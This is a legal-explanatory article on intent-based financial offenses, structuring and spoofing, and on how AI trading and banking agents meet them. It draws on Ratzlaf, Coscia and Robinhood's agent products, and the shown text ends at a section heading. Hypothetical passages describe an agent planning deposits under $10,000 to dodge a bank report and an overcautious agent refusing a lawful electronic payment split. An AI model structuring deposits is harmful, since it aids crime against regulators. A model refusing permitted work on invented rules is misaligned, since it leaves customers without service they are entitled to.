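# Financial offenses that turn on purpose or knowledge, and what they ask of AI trading and banking agents

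## How identical transactions can be lawful or unlawful

Many financial offenses combine an outward act, such as a deposit, an order or a trade, with a mental element, which is the purpose, intent or knowledge that the law requires. In some, the act can look ordinary, so whether it is lawful depends almost entirely on the mental element. Structuring means splitting up cash transactions to avoid a bank report. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone trades against them. Wash trading means arranging trades that look genuine but leave the trader's position and risk unchanged. Insider trading means trading while aware of important nonpublic information.

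A baker and a florist each take in $19,000 in cash a week and deposit $9,500 on Tuesday and $9,500 on Friday. A US bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer's cash deposits or withdrawals exceed $10,000 in one business day, so the bank files no report on either of them. The baker makes two trips because she dislikes carrying $19,000 at once, while the florist does so to keep the bank from filing a report. Their account records are identical, but only the florist is committing the offense of structuring. Two cases form a matched pair when their transactions are identical but one is lawful and the other unlawful, and they differ only in purpose or in the information someone held.

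### Purpose, knowledge, motive and intent

The florist's case follows an example that the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994). In the example, a small business operator knows that the tax authorities can read banks' reports, so she deposits $9,500 twice a week, instead of more than $10,000 once, to lower her risk of an audit. The Court used the example to argue that people who split deposits do not always have sinister motives, but she is still clearly trying to prevent a report.

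Purpose is the result that a person acts to bring about. One way to find it is to imagine that the reporting rule disappeared tomorrow. The florist would go back to one trip a week, and the baker would carry on making two. (This is an aid to thinking, and courts do not apply it as a formal test.)

The florist has to know that banks file reports, because she can't try to avoid a report she has never heard of. The baker may know about the reports too, and may even realize that her two trips spare the bank from filing one. But she doesn't make two trips for that reason, so she lacks the purpose that structuring requires.

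A motive is the reason behind a purpose, and the two are easy to confuse. The Supreme Court mentioned people who keep deposits small because they fear that a bank's reports will attract burglars, or because they want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. A jeweler worried about burglars would share the baker's motive, fear of theft, but not his purpose of carrying less cash. The jeweler's motive is more sympathetic than a drug dealer's, but his purpose, like the florist's, is to prevent a report.

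Knowledge can also mean knowledge of the law. Someone might split deposits to avoid a report without knowing that doing so is a crime. Whether that ignorance is a defense depends on the statute. In *Ratzlaf* (1994), five of the nine justices held that it was, because the penalty then covered only "willful" violations. Congress changed the provision later that year.

"Intent" is the loosest of these words. The baker and the florist both deposit $9,500 deliberately, but that doesn't help a prosecutor determine whether either broke the law. The Supreme Court has cited lower courts that used "specific intent to commit the crime" to mean roughly a purpose to disobey the law. In spoofing, the relevant intent is the trader's plan to cancel the order. It's usually safer to ask exactly what an offense requires the person to have wanted, planned or known than to rely on the label.

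### Orders, cancellations and market makers

For each stock or futures contract, an exchange keeps an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody is willing to trade at that price, the order stays in the book until another trader takes it or the trader who placed it cancels it. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the best orders in the book.

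Suppose the highest bid for a share is $20.00 and the lowest offer is $20.02. A new limit order to buy 500 shares at $20.00 joins the queue of bids at that price. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated exchange for testing AI trading agents, which follows the usual rule that the best price trades first and, at equal prices, the earliest order trades first. An order can also trade in part, so 200 of the 500 shares might change hands while the other 300 stay in the queue.

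Traders often cancel resting orders, and market makers do it more than most. A market maker keeps a bid and an offer in the book at the same time and earns the difference between them. Buying 500 shares at $20.00 and selling them at $20.02 earns $10. If bad news lowers the share's value to $19.90, a bid left at $20.00 would overpay by ten cents a share, so the market maker has to cancel it and post a lower one. This happens with every small movement of the price, so a lawful business produces a long record of canceled orders.

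Orders can affect prices before they trade, because other people react to what the book displays. Nandi and colleagues measure the balance of the book as

I = (B − A) / (B + A),

where B is the total quantity waiting to buy and A the total quantity waiting to sell. With 6,000 shares bid and 2,000 offered, I is 0.5. They fitted this measure to one day of Nasdaq data from June 2012, using the three best price levels on each side. For Microsoft, an imbalance of 0.5 went with a price rise of about an eighth of a cent over the next second. Intel showed a somewhat smaller effect, and Apple, Amazon and Google almost none.

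One old trading day is weak evidence of how large the effect is today, and the correlation could arise because buyers place more orders when they already expect a rise. The same researchers therefore tried a second simulator, ABIDES, in which nobody had programmed a response to displayed orders. Within five seconds, displaying orders close to the best price moved the midpoint between bid and offer in the orders' direction by roughly a quarter of the gap between the two. A large bid can apparently raise the price a little without any shares being traded.

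The same orders can be lawful or unlawful depending on the trader's intent. Suppose a trader bids for 5,000 shares, the price edges up, and the trader cancels the bid ten seconds later. The trader may be a market maker who saw some news, or may have wanted to sell and never meant to buy. In either case, the exchange receives the same two messages, an order and a cancellation.

### What AI agents can do with accounts

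An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or moving money, on behalf of a person or firm, called the agent's principal. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting ordinary customers connect outside agents such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that allows AI tools to take actions on other companies' services. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists functions including placing orders, canceling open orders, looking up past orders, and simulating an order to get warnings before sending it. The agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking.

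On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced an in-app version of its trading agents for people with no experience connecting software. The customer names the agent, puts money in a separate account, picks a model and types instructions. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) described a demonstration that offered two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and accepted instructions as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Roberts reported that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, whereas Robinhood promised it "soon" to eligible US customers. By November, the comparison site Finder was describing the in-app agents as available to customers.

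The limits have changed quickly. At launch, the agents could buy shares and sell what they had bought, but could not sell short. According to Finder, they can now also trade options and cryptocurrency. They still cannot place options orders that combine several contracts, trade futures, or transfer, stake or lend crypto. The in-app agents ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that off. Robinhood is still rolling out approvals for outside agents, and some customers do not have them. The Loops feature, which would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock, has not launched.

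Early use looks heavy. Robinhood reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times for each of the roughly 150,000 customers who had opened agent accounts by then. Roberts described this as "transacting," but checking a share price also counts as using a tool, and most of the uses are probably lookups.

Other agents can spend money without trading. Robinhood (2026) launched a credit card for agents alongside the trading product in May. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects.

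An agent's connection affects what it may do with money more than its model does. Around the time of Robinhood's May launch, The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* noted that ChatGPT's own finance features could analyze a user's accounts but could not trade. Customers could, however, connect ChatGPT to Robinhood and have it place orders there. None of these products can physically deposit cash, but an agent can still plan the florist's deposits, put them in her calendar and keep her books.

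### What the agent can read and the institution cannot

A bank's systems record the amount, time and place of each deposit. A broker's systems record order flow, the sequence of orders, changes, cancellations and trades that an account sends to a market. Rules that look for patterns in such data can be useful, but Nandi and colleagues say outright that the ones in their simulator do not estimate intent. An agent working for the customer may have a good deal more in front of it:

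- The principal's instructions. "Keep every deposit under ten thousand so the bank doesn't report it" and "I hate carrying this much cash" lead to the same two deposits.
- Documents. An agent with access to an executive's files might read a draft merger agreement an hour before the executive asks it to buy the target's shares.
- Earlier messages. An odd instruction today may make sense only next to a remark from three weeks ago.
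- The agent's own plan. If the agent has worked out that it will post five large bids and withdraw them as soon as a sale goes through, the plan settles what the bids are for.

An AI agent may also have an unusually full view of one customer's finances. An agent connected to Robinhood can trade in only one account but, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, can read the positions, balances and order history of every account the customer holds there.

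A broker can sometimes find out what a customer told an agent to do. When it launched the product, Robinhood said that if a trade or payment looks off, its support staff can compare what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. But this review happens after someone has noticed a problem and is not routine supervision. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the third-party agents its customers use. For the in-app agents, 卜's Chinese-language report *睡着觉也能炒股* relays Robinhood's assurance that customers' conversations with them stay private and that the AI companies have agreed not to retain the data. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that some of the best evidence of purpose may be hard to recover later.

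An agent can have evidence that a bank or broker lacks, but it can also miss evidence. A careful florist would write only "remind me to deposit $9,500 every Tuesday and Friday", which gives her agent no more information than the teller has. She could also lie to the agent or give half of the job to a different one. And an agent that reads one customer's accounts cannot compare them with anyone else's, whereas a broker can notice that two of its customers keep trading with each other at odd prices.

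### When the purpose is in the agent's plan

Now suppose that the florist has never heard of currency transaction reports. She tells her agent to get the week's cash into the bank with as little paperwork as possible. The agent works out that two deposits of $9,500 will avoid a report and schedules them. The aim of avoiding the report appears only in the agent's plan.

Courts attribute intent to people and firms, but it is unsettled whether an AI model can itself have the intent that an offense requires. According to *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the legal system today "always aims its commands at human beings" and regulates companies through the people who act for them. The paper describes a different approach, a law-following AI, which is an agent designed to refuse illegal actions even when its principal orders them.

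For now, brokers handle this by contract. Robinhood tells customers that they are responsible for the trades their agents place and that all investment decisions are theirs. Roberts reports that the company likens its agents' suggestions and actions to what a customer might get from the internet or a friend, and that it remains unclear who would be liable if something went wrong. Such terms can settle who bears a loss, but they would not help a prosecutor prove that the florist, who had never heard of the report, made two deposits to avoid it.

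## Structuring: splitting cash to avoid a bank report

Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code makes structuring a crime. Before Congress enacted it in 1986, prosecutors charged people who split up their cash with concealing facts from the government. Some federal appeals courts rejected those charges, partly because no law told bank customers not to split their cash.

### What the statute forbids

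OpenJurist's *31 USC 5324* prohibits three acts when done "for the purpose of evading" a bank's reporting requirements: causing the bank to skip a required report, causing it to file one with a material omission or misstatement, and structuring a transaction. It also prohibits attempting any of these acts or helping someone else structure a transaction. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender breaks another federal law at the same time or structures as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

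The statute leaves the word "structure" undefined. The Treasury supplied a definition by regulation, which now stands at 31 C.F.R. 1010.100(xx), and FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for federal bank examiners, quotes it. It has these elements:

- A person acts alone, together with others, or on behalf of others. An employee who carries the florist's cash to the bank can commit the offense too, if he shares her purpose.
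- The person conducts, or attempts to conduct, one or more transactions in currency, meaning coins and banknotes. One deposit can be enough. Someone with $15,000 could structure by depositing $9,500 and keeping the rest at home.
- The amount, the number of banks and the number of days do not matter. The florist could deposit $3,000 at each of six banks over two weeks and never come near $10,000 at any of them.
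- The person does this for the purpose of evading a CTR.

Without the last element, the definition would cover almost anyone who uses cash, including the baker. An old Internal Revenue Service (IRS) manual, *4.26.13.1 Overview*, explains that deposits spread over several days or banks count as structuring only if the purpose is to evade the report.

Structuring also requires a report to evade. When Congress was considering the law, a Senate committee gave the example of someone who splits $2,000 into four transactions of $500. That person is not liable, because the bank would not have reported a single transaction of $2,000.

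### The gambler and the cashier's checks

On October 20, 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at the High Sierra Casino in Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay, and he came back with $100,000 in cash. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check (a check drawn on a bank's own funds) for the full amount without reporting it. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks.

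Banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf went from bank to bank buying checks for $9,500 each. At some banks he and his wife each tried to buy a check, then canceled when they learned the bank would have to file a report. He paid off $76,000 this way, which works out to eight checks. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more checks.

Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the casino employee who had escorted them. Ratzlaf admitted on appeal that he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to avoid triggering it. He argued that this was not enough to convict him, because the penalty applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law and prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal.

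In 1994, five justices agreed with him. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the ban on structuring already required a purpose of evading the report, so the word "willfully" would add nothing if it required only that same purpose. Courts had also read "willfully" in neighboring provisions to require a purpose to disobey the law.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, replied that "willfully" could be redundant for structuring, which already specified a mental element. The same penalty clause covered several reporting duties, and the word still added a requirement for those that mentioned no mental element.

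The justices also disagreed about whether an ordinary person would sense that structuring is wrong. The government argued that nobody does it innocently. Ginsburg replied with the examples about audits, burglars and former spouses, and added that the law often lets people arrange their affairs to avoid crossing a threshold. In the 1860s, a person who owed $20 could pay with two $10 checks and avoid a two-cent stamp duty. Taxpayers in the 1990s could give someone $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day without having to report either gift.

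Blackmun thought these comparisons failed because Congress had specifically outlawed splitting cash to avoid the bank's report. He seems right about the examples, which show only that structuring can look harmless to someone who has never heard of the ban. That was a reason to want fair warning, but not evidence that Congress meant to allow structuring.

Blackmun also predicted that prosecutors would struggle to prove that defendants knew the law, while the majority expected juries to infer this knowledge from their behavior. Blackmun was closer to the truth in the short run. According to the Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law, and people already convicted filed a large number of petitions.

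Congress responded within the year. For offenses completed after September 23, 1994, it removed the willfulness requirement and gave section 5324 its own penalties. A prosecutor still has to prove that the defendant knew banks must report cash above $10,000 and meant to prevent a report. The defendant's ignorance of the ban on structuring no longer matters, and neither does the source of the money.

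### The same $9,500 deposits under today's law

A third customer, a caterer, makes the same two $9,500 deposits a week as the baker and the florist. All three know about CTRs.

| Customer | Reason for splitting the cash | What the customer would do if CTRs did not exist | Structuring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | To carry less cash at once | Still make two deposits | No |
| Florist | To lower the risk of a tax audit by preventing a report | Make one deposit | Yes |
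| Caterer | To hide wealth from a former wife by preventing a report | Make one deposit | Yes |

The florist may have paid all her taxes and dread only the weeks an audit would take, and the caterer may have good reason to fear his former wife. These facts are not a defense, though a judge might consider them at sentencing.

The caterer is structuring only if he keeps his deposits small so that the bank files no report for his former wife to find. Hiding money from her is not structuring in itself. If he opened an account at a bank where nobody knew his family and deposited the whole $19,000 there each week, he would be concealing his wealth, perhaps in breach of a divorce court's orders, but the bank would file its report as usual.

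The baker might also arrange her deposits both to carry less cash and to prevent a report. The innocent reason may not protect her, because section 5324 does not require evasion to be the only purpose.

### What a bank has to report

A bank doesn't need to suspect anything to file a CTR. To decide whether to file one, it totals a customer's cash deposits and withdrawals separately, and includes cash that other people deposit on the customer's behalf.

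A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which a financial institution tells the authorities that a customer's activity may be unlawful. One ground for filing is that the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that someone designed one or more related transactions, totaling at least $5,000, to avoid a CTR. The bank usually has 30 days to file after first noticing the facts, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. By avoiding a routine form that banks file millions of times a year, the florist may therefore end up in a report that describes her as a suspected criminal.

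Banks do not have to file a SAR every time deposits cluster just below $10,000, though they have often worried that they do. Under *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and four banking regulators issued in October 2025, the "mere presence" of transactions at or near the threshold does not require a SAR unless the bank has some reason to suspect evasion.

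The agencies presented this as a clarification of existing law, and the examiners' manual already contained similar guidance. FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, and warns bank staff not to assume structuring. They may need to check the account's history and what else they know about the customer. The bank has a much better reason for suspicion than these amounts if a customer takes back part of a deposit on learning that it will file a CTR. The Ratzlafs did something similar when they canceled their second checks.

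Sphinx's *What is Structuring in Banking?*, a compliance vendor's guide, attributes to FinCEN a count of 1.25 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) for structuring in fiscal 2025, about a quarter of all SARs. These reports record suspicions, and nobody knows how many of the customers were trying to avoid a bank report. Monitoring based on amounts alone would probably flag many innocent customers for each one who was structuring.

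The agencies added that a bank does not have to write down why it decided against filing. This saves work, but if the baker comes under suspicion again a year later, her explanation may not be in the bank's records.

### Seizing lawfully earned money

The government can also take money involved in structuring without convicting anyone, by filing a civil forfeiture lawsuit to keep it. It only has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred.

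In *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who audits the IRS, reviewed cases in which the IRS had seized money for suspected structuring. According to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals*, the auditors found no evidence in 252 of the 278 cases (91 percent) that the money came from an illegal source or involved any other illegal activity. Of those 252 cases, 210 mainly affected businesses that handle cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations.

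The government kept $17.1 million in 231 of the cases where the money came from a lawful source, or about $74,000 per case. IRS agents mostly relied on the pattern of deposits to get a seizure warrant, and usually interviewed the owner only after taking the money. In 54 investigations, the owners gave defenses or explanations that TIGTA judged realistic. In 43 of those, the auditors found no evidence that the IRS had considered what the owners said. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of settling the forfeiture.

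Techdirt's headline calls the owners innocent, which goes further than the audit did. Having lawful money doesn't make someone innocent of structuring, since the florist's money is lawful too and she is guilty. The figures do show that investigators acted on the evidence that the baker and the florist share, and left the question of whether the owners split their cash to avoid a report until after the seizure.

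By then, the IRS had changed its policy. On October 17, 2014, it stopped pursuing structuring seizures of lawfully earned money except in unusual circumstances. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. The Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that it had reviewed requests to return money in 256 structuring forfeitures.

On July 1, 2019, Congress limited when the IRS can seize property for structuring. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the money must have come from an illegal source, or the owner must have structured it to hide another crime. The IRS must try to find and notify the owners within 30 days. An owner who requests a hearing in time gets the property back unless a court finds probable cause for the structuring and for either the illegal source or the other crime.

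The limit applies to seizures by the IRS and doesn't change the offense itself. If the florist reports all her income, the IRS can't seize her deposits for structuring, but a prosecutor can still charge her with it. If she is hiding income from the tax authorities, the IRS may also be able to seize the money.

### Proposals to raise the threshold

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has never adjusted it for inflation. Adjusted for inflation, it would now be more than $70,000. Banks filed about 21.5 million CTRs in 2025. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited a GAO finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 percent of such reports. GAO recommended raising the threshold, among other changes.

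A House bill, H.R. 1799, would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000. The text offered by Loudermilk (2026), *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, would give the Treasury 180 days to make the change and require an update every five years. The committee sent the bill to the full House on March 19, 2026. Benesch's *The “Streamline Act” Seeks to Raise Reporting Thresholds* describes a Senate bill, introduced in October 2025, with the same figure.

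Supporters then tried to attach the change to the annual defense bill, but failed in the House. The version the House passed in July has no financial-services provisions, according to America's Credit Unions' *House clears FY27 NDAA, government funding through Dec. 4*. The Senate still had to pass its own version, and ASA did not expect a vote on a compromise until after the midterm elections (*FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

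The Treasury could also change the threshold without Congress, since it set the threshold by regulation. FinCEN left the threshold out of the compliance rule it proposed in 2026. In July its director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers that officials were discussing the thresholds "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership" (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The threshold was then still $10,000.

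With a $30,000 threshold, the florist could deposit all her cash at once without a report, and splitting it would no longer be structuring. A business that takes in $50,000 a week would have to choose, as she did, between making one reported deposit and splitting the cash. The change would spare many small businesses from suspicion, but banks would still have to work out why customers with more cash than the new threshold split their deposits.

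### A banking agent that plans cash deposits

An agent that plans deposits can book an armored-car pickup, decide how much cash goes in each bag and fill in the deposit slips. A person who does this work for someone else's scheme risks liability under section 5324 for assisting. The casino employee who escorted Ratzlaf became a defendant. Whether or not an AI agent could itself be held liable, the people who direct it or knowingly use its plans can be.

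The CTR rule covers only cash transactions, so it doesn't apply to much of an agent's work. An agent can transfer money between accounts, pay suppliers by card or wire, deposit checks, or split a $19,000 electronic payment in two without affecting whether a CTR is filed. Ratzlaf's casino could likewise have accepted a cashier's check for the whole debt without filing a report, although buying that check with cash would have led to one. An agent that refused to split an electronic invoice because "transactions over $10,000 must be reported" would be misapplying the rule.

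But the exemption has limits. SARs cover transfers as well as cash. Section 5324 also prohibits evading some recordkeeping requirements for banks, and separate parts of it cover cash payments to ordinary businesses and money carried across the border. An agent should check which rule applies before concluding that an electronic payment is safe to split.

Suppose an agent books two $9,500 cash pickups, one for Saturday and one for Monday, and the courier deposits each the same day. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* (2013) and the provision just before it, a bank treats a weekend deposit as if it arrived on the next business day, so the bank would count $19,000 for Monday and file a CTR. The agent can move the Monday pickup to Tuesday because the courier charges less without doing anything wrong, but if it makes the change to keep Monday's total under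 $10,000, it has planned a structured deposit, even if its principal never mentioned reports.

When the florist, who knows nothing about CTRs, asks for "as little paperwork as possible", an agent can go wrong by treating the bank's report as paperwork to minimize. The agent can schedule deposits around opening hours, courier fees, safety and her need for funds, and should let the bank file any report the deposits trigger. If it has already split the deposits to avoid a report, it should correct the plan and tell her why. Once she understands the reason, she can't keep using the schedule and claim she didn't know about the report.

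An agent can handle most cash deposits without asking about their purpose. If a baker wants pickups on Tuesdays and Fridays, for example, the agent can simply arrange them. It should ask when an instruction includes an unexplained limit just below $10,000, or splits one day's cash among several banks or people for no apparent reason. "What is the $9,500 limit for?" is a better question than "Is this for safety?", which suggests an answer to the customer. The customer might have a legitimate reason, such as shop insurance that covers only $10,000 of cash in transit.

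The agent can also offer another way to meet the stated need. A baker who dislikes carrying $19,000 may be happy to have an armored car collect it all at once. The florist will probably find a reason to decline. But a baker who thinks the courier is too expensive might also decline, so a refusal suggests structuring but doesn't prove it.

When the customer says the aim is to keep the bank from filing, the agent should refuse to choose amounts, dates, branches or people for that purpose, whether the customer is a drug dealer or the florist who wants to avoid an audit. It can still offer to deposit the full amount, and explain that the bank files the CTR, that the form is routine, and that splitting cash to avoid it is a crime. If the florist then says she just hates carrying cash, the agent should still take her earlier message into account. It could book a single pickup, which would solve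 the problem she now describes, but it should not help her split the cash.

### When the agent belongs to the bank

An outside agent that works for the florist normally has no duty to file a SAR, because that duty falls on financial institutions such as banks, casinos, brokers and insurers. But if she types "keep each deposit under ten thousand so you don't have to report me" to the bank's own agent in its app, the bank has direct evidence of her purpose, not just deposits close to the threshold, and it will probably have to file.

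Federal law forbids a bank and those acting for it from telling a person involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it, or disclosing information that would reveal that a SAR exists. A bank's agent therefore can't tell the florist that the bank has filed a SAR. It also shouldn't tell her that it has sent her message to the team that prepares SARs, because that would come close to revealing one.

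Denials can reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR) too. If the agent tells the baker "no, we haven't reported you" and tells the florist "I can't discuss that", the florist can work out that the bank has filed one. The agent needs to tell every customer that the bank does not discuss whether it has filed SARs, which doesn't require it to lie. The simplest protection is to give the model that talks to customers no access to SAR files, so that it can't leak them by accident or under clever questioning.

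The agent can still show the florist her own deposits, tell her that a cash deposit above $10,000 will lead to a CTR, and explain why it won't help her avoid one. Treasury officials even proposed in 1988 requiring banks to tell cash customers about the ban on structuring, though they withdrew the proposal the next year. A bank's agent can give that warning in the same words to anyone who asks about splitting cash, whether or not the bank suspects them.

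## Spoofing: placing orders meant to be canceled

A spoofer places an order while planning to cancel it, and other traders react to this false information. Structuring, by contrast, keeps information from the government. US law has banned spoofing by name since 2010 in the markets for futures and swaps. Futures are binding agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and swaps are related contracts.

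### Why displayed orders move prices, and why most never trade

A trader who sees a bid for several hundred contracts will usually guess that somebody wants to buy a lot. Other buyers may raise their bids to buy first, and sellers may hold out for a higher price. Kirsch (2025) explained for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Gregg Smith* that traders on CME Group's US futures exchanges assume that whoever placed an order wants to trade at that price.

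A large visible buy order can push the price up before it is filled, so honest traders have a reason to hide their large orders. Someone who really wants to buy 200 contracts on CME can use an iceberg order, which displays only a small part of the total at a time. A spoofer displays the whole order because he wants it to move the price.

Market makers can cancel most of their orders in routine trading. A market maker who keeps one bid and one offer in the book, and replaces both at every small price change, might place 25 pairs before anyone trades with her. By then she has canceled 49 of her 50 orders, or 98 percent, though she was willing to trade on any of them.

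Michael Coscia, a futures trader appealing a spoofing conviction, used the same figure for real markets, arguing that high-frequency traders, who trade by computer in fractions of a second, cancel 98 percent of their orders. The appeals court's opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), records this number without endorsing it, and Coscia had every reason to make cancellation look normal. For US stocks, the SEC's *Summary Metrics by Exchange* (2025) provides official ratios of cancellations to trades at each exchange, with data through September 2025. For futures, Coscia's own trial produced a lower figure than his 98 percent. Nearly two-thirds of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange never traded, and even the prosecutors treated those orders as genuine.

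### The ban and the CFTC's guidance

Congress banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act, its overhaul of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The provision, 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C), applies to any trading, practice or conduct on a registered market that is spoofing, is "of the character of" spoofing, or is "commonly known to the trade as" spoofing. The statute defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

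The provision does not cover ordinary shares. In stock markets, regulators and prosecutors rely on general laws against fraud and manipulation. Robinhood's agents cannot trade futures, so these general laws are the relevant ones for them.

In *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, explained how it interprets the spoofing ban. Congress set a different mental element for each of the two other bans in the same part of the statute. Buying above the lowest available offer is illegal whatever the trader's state of mind, while disrupting the closing period, when the exchange sets its official price, is illegal only if the trader acted at least recklessly. Spoofing requires intent, so the CFTC does not treat careless or even reckless trading as spoofing.

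Under the guidance, a trader may cancel an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade, for example by withdrawing the rest of an order after part of it has traded. But a partial trade doesn't automatically clear her, because someone may have filled a spoof order before she could cancel it. The CFTC also says it does not need to find a pattern, so a single order can be enough if the trader placed it intending to cancel it before it traded.

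Trade associations for futures and securities firms had asked the CFTC to also require proof of an intent to manipulate. They warned that the ban would otherwise catch legitimate practices that are "objectively indistinguishable" from spoofing. The CFTC refused because the statute contains no such requirement, and said it would look at market conditions, the trader's usual behavior and which of her orders traded. Honest and dishonest orders can look identical, as the associations said, but their proposal would not have made them easier to tell apart, because an intent to manipulate is no more visible in the order book than an intent to cancel.

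They also described traders who order more than they need, to be sure of getting enough, and then cancel the rest. The guidance doesn't settle their case directly. Its example of a likely violation is someone who intends to cancel the entire order, so a trader who wants at least part of her order filled is probably safe.

Read literally, the ban might also cover a trader who places an order only to test her connection to the exchange and plans to cancel it at once. Kirsch says the key question is whether the trader meant to cancel "in order to manipulate the market", a test she would not meet. The defendants in the cases below were all accused of trying to move prices, so the courts did not have to decide whether the ban covers orders like hers.

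### One sequence of orders, two traders

Suppose an oil futures contract covers 1,000 barrels, the highest bid is $70.00 a barrel and the lowest offer is $70.02. The exchange records the following:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | An account offers 5 contracts at $70.03 |
| 10:00:00.2 | The same account bids for 50 contracts at $70.01 |
| 10:00:00.9 | Another trader buys the 5 contracts at $70.03 |
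| 10:00:01.0 | The account cancels its bid for 50 contracts |

The account may belong to a market maker. She has sold 45 more contracts than she has bought this morning and wants to buy them back, so her bid is much larger than her offer. Just before 10:00:01.0, the price of oil drops on another exchange, and she now thinks a barrel is worth $69.98. At her current bid she would overpay by three cents a barrel, or $1,500 on 50 contracts, so she cancels it and prepares a lower one. Half a second earlier, she would have been glad to buy the 50 contracts at that price.

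Or the bid may belong to a trader who owns 5 contracts. He could sell them immediately at $70.00, but he wants $70.03, which would bring in another $150. He places the large bid so that other traders will think demand is rising, and he cancels it once his 5 contracts sell. If somebody had sold him the 50 contracts, he would have owned $3.5 million of oil that he never wanted.

The price on the other exchange might have dropped in both cases, so even a complete record of both markets would not distinguish them. Without the drop, the market maker would have left her bid in place, while the trader would have canceled his anyway. The legal difference is what each of them intended when placing the bid at 10:00:00.2.

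The market maker knew even then that she would probably cancel, because she cancels nearly all her orders. But expecting to cancel is different from intending to. Similarly, the baker in the earlier example knew that her two deposits would spare the bank a report, but that was not her purpose.

### Coscia's two programs

In 2011, Coscia hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to build two trading programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. He ran them for about ten weeks, starting in August. The programs placed a small order, sometimes for only five contracts, on one side of the market and much larger orders, often for fifty or more, on the other. At times the large orders exposed him to as much as $50 million of trades.

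Ripple's opinion describes one round of trading in copper futures that took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia offered to sell 5 contracts at 32755, in the exchange's units, above the market price. He then placed large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750, each higher than the last by the smallest step the exchange allows. The price rose and his 5 contracts sold. He then did the same in reverse, bidding for 5 contracts at 32750 while offering a total of 184 at 32770 and then 32765. The price fell, he bought his 5 contracts one step below his selling price, and the program canceled the large offers.

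Coscia repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million. He placed more than 450,000 large orders, so he earned roughly $3 for each. A trader from the firm Citadel testified to losing $480 to him in 400 milliseconds, and one from XTX Markets thought his firm had probably lost a few hundred thousand dollars.

A grand jury indicted Coscia in October 2014 for spoofing and commodities fraud. After a seven-day trial the following year, a jury convicted him on every count. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison and two years of supervised release. The sentence depended partly on other traders' losses. Nobody could calculate those across thousands of anonymous trades, so the judge used Coscia's profit as an estimate. In August 2017 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Chicago, upheld the convictions and the sentence.

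On appeal, Coscia argued that the ban was unconstitutionally vague. Congress had put "spoofing" in quotation marks and referred to the trade's use of the term, but he said the trade had no agreed definition and the CFTC had issued no rule to supply one. The court answered that the parenthesis in the statute defines the term. A nearby ban on "wash sales" also refers to the trade's usage but has no such parenthesis.

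Coscia also argued that prosecutors could charge whomever they liked, since high-frequency traders cancel almost all their orders and nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs. Ripple replied that Coscia's conduct fell so clearly within the ban that he could not object on behalf of hypothetical honest traders. Ripple added that because prosecutors have to prove intent, they can charge only people they believe a jury will find had that intent.

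The second reply is more convincing about convictions than about investigations. An innocent market maker can expect a jury to acquit her, but she may first have to explain thousands of cancellations to investigators.

### What proved that he meant to cancel

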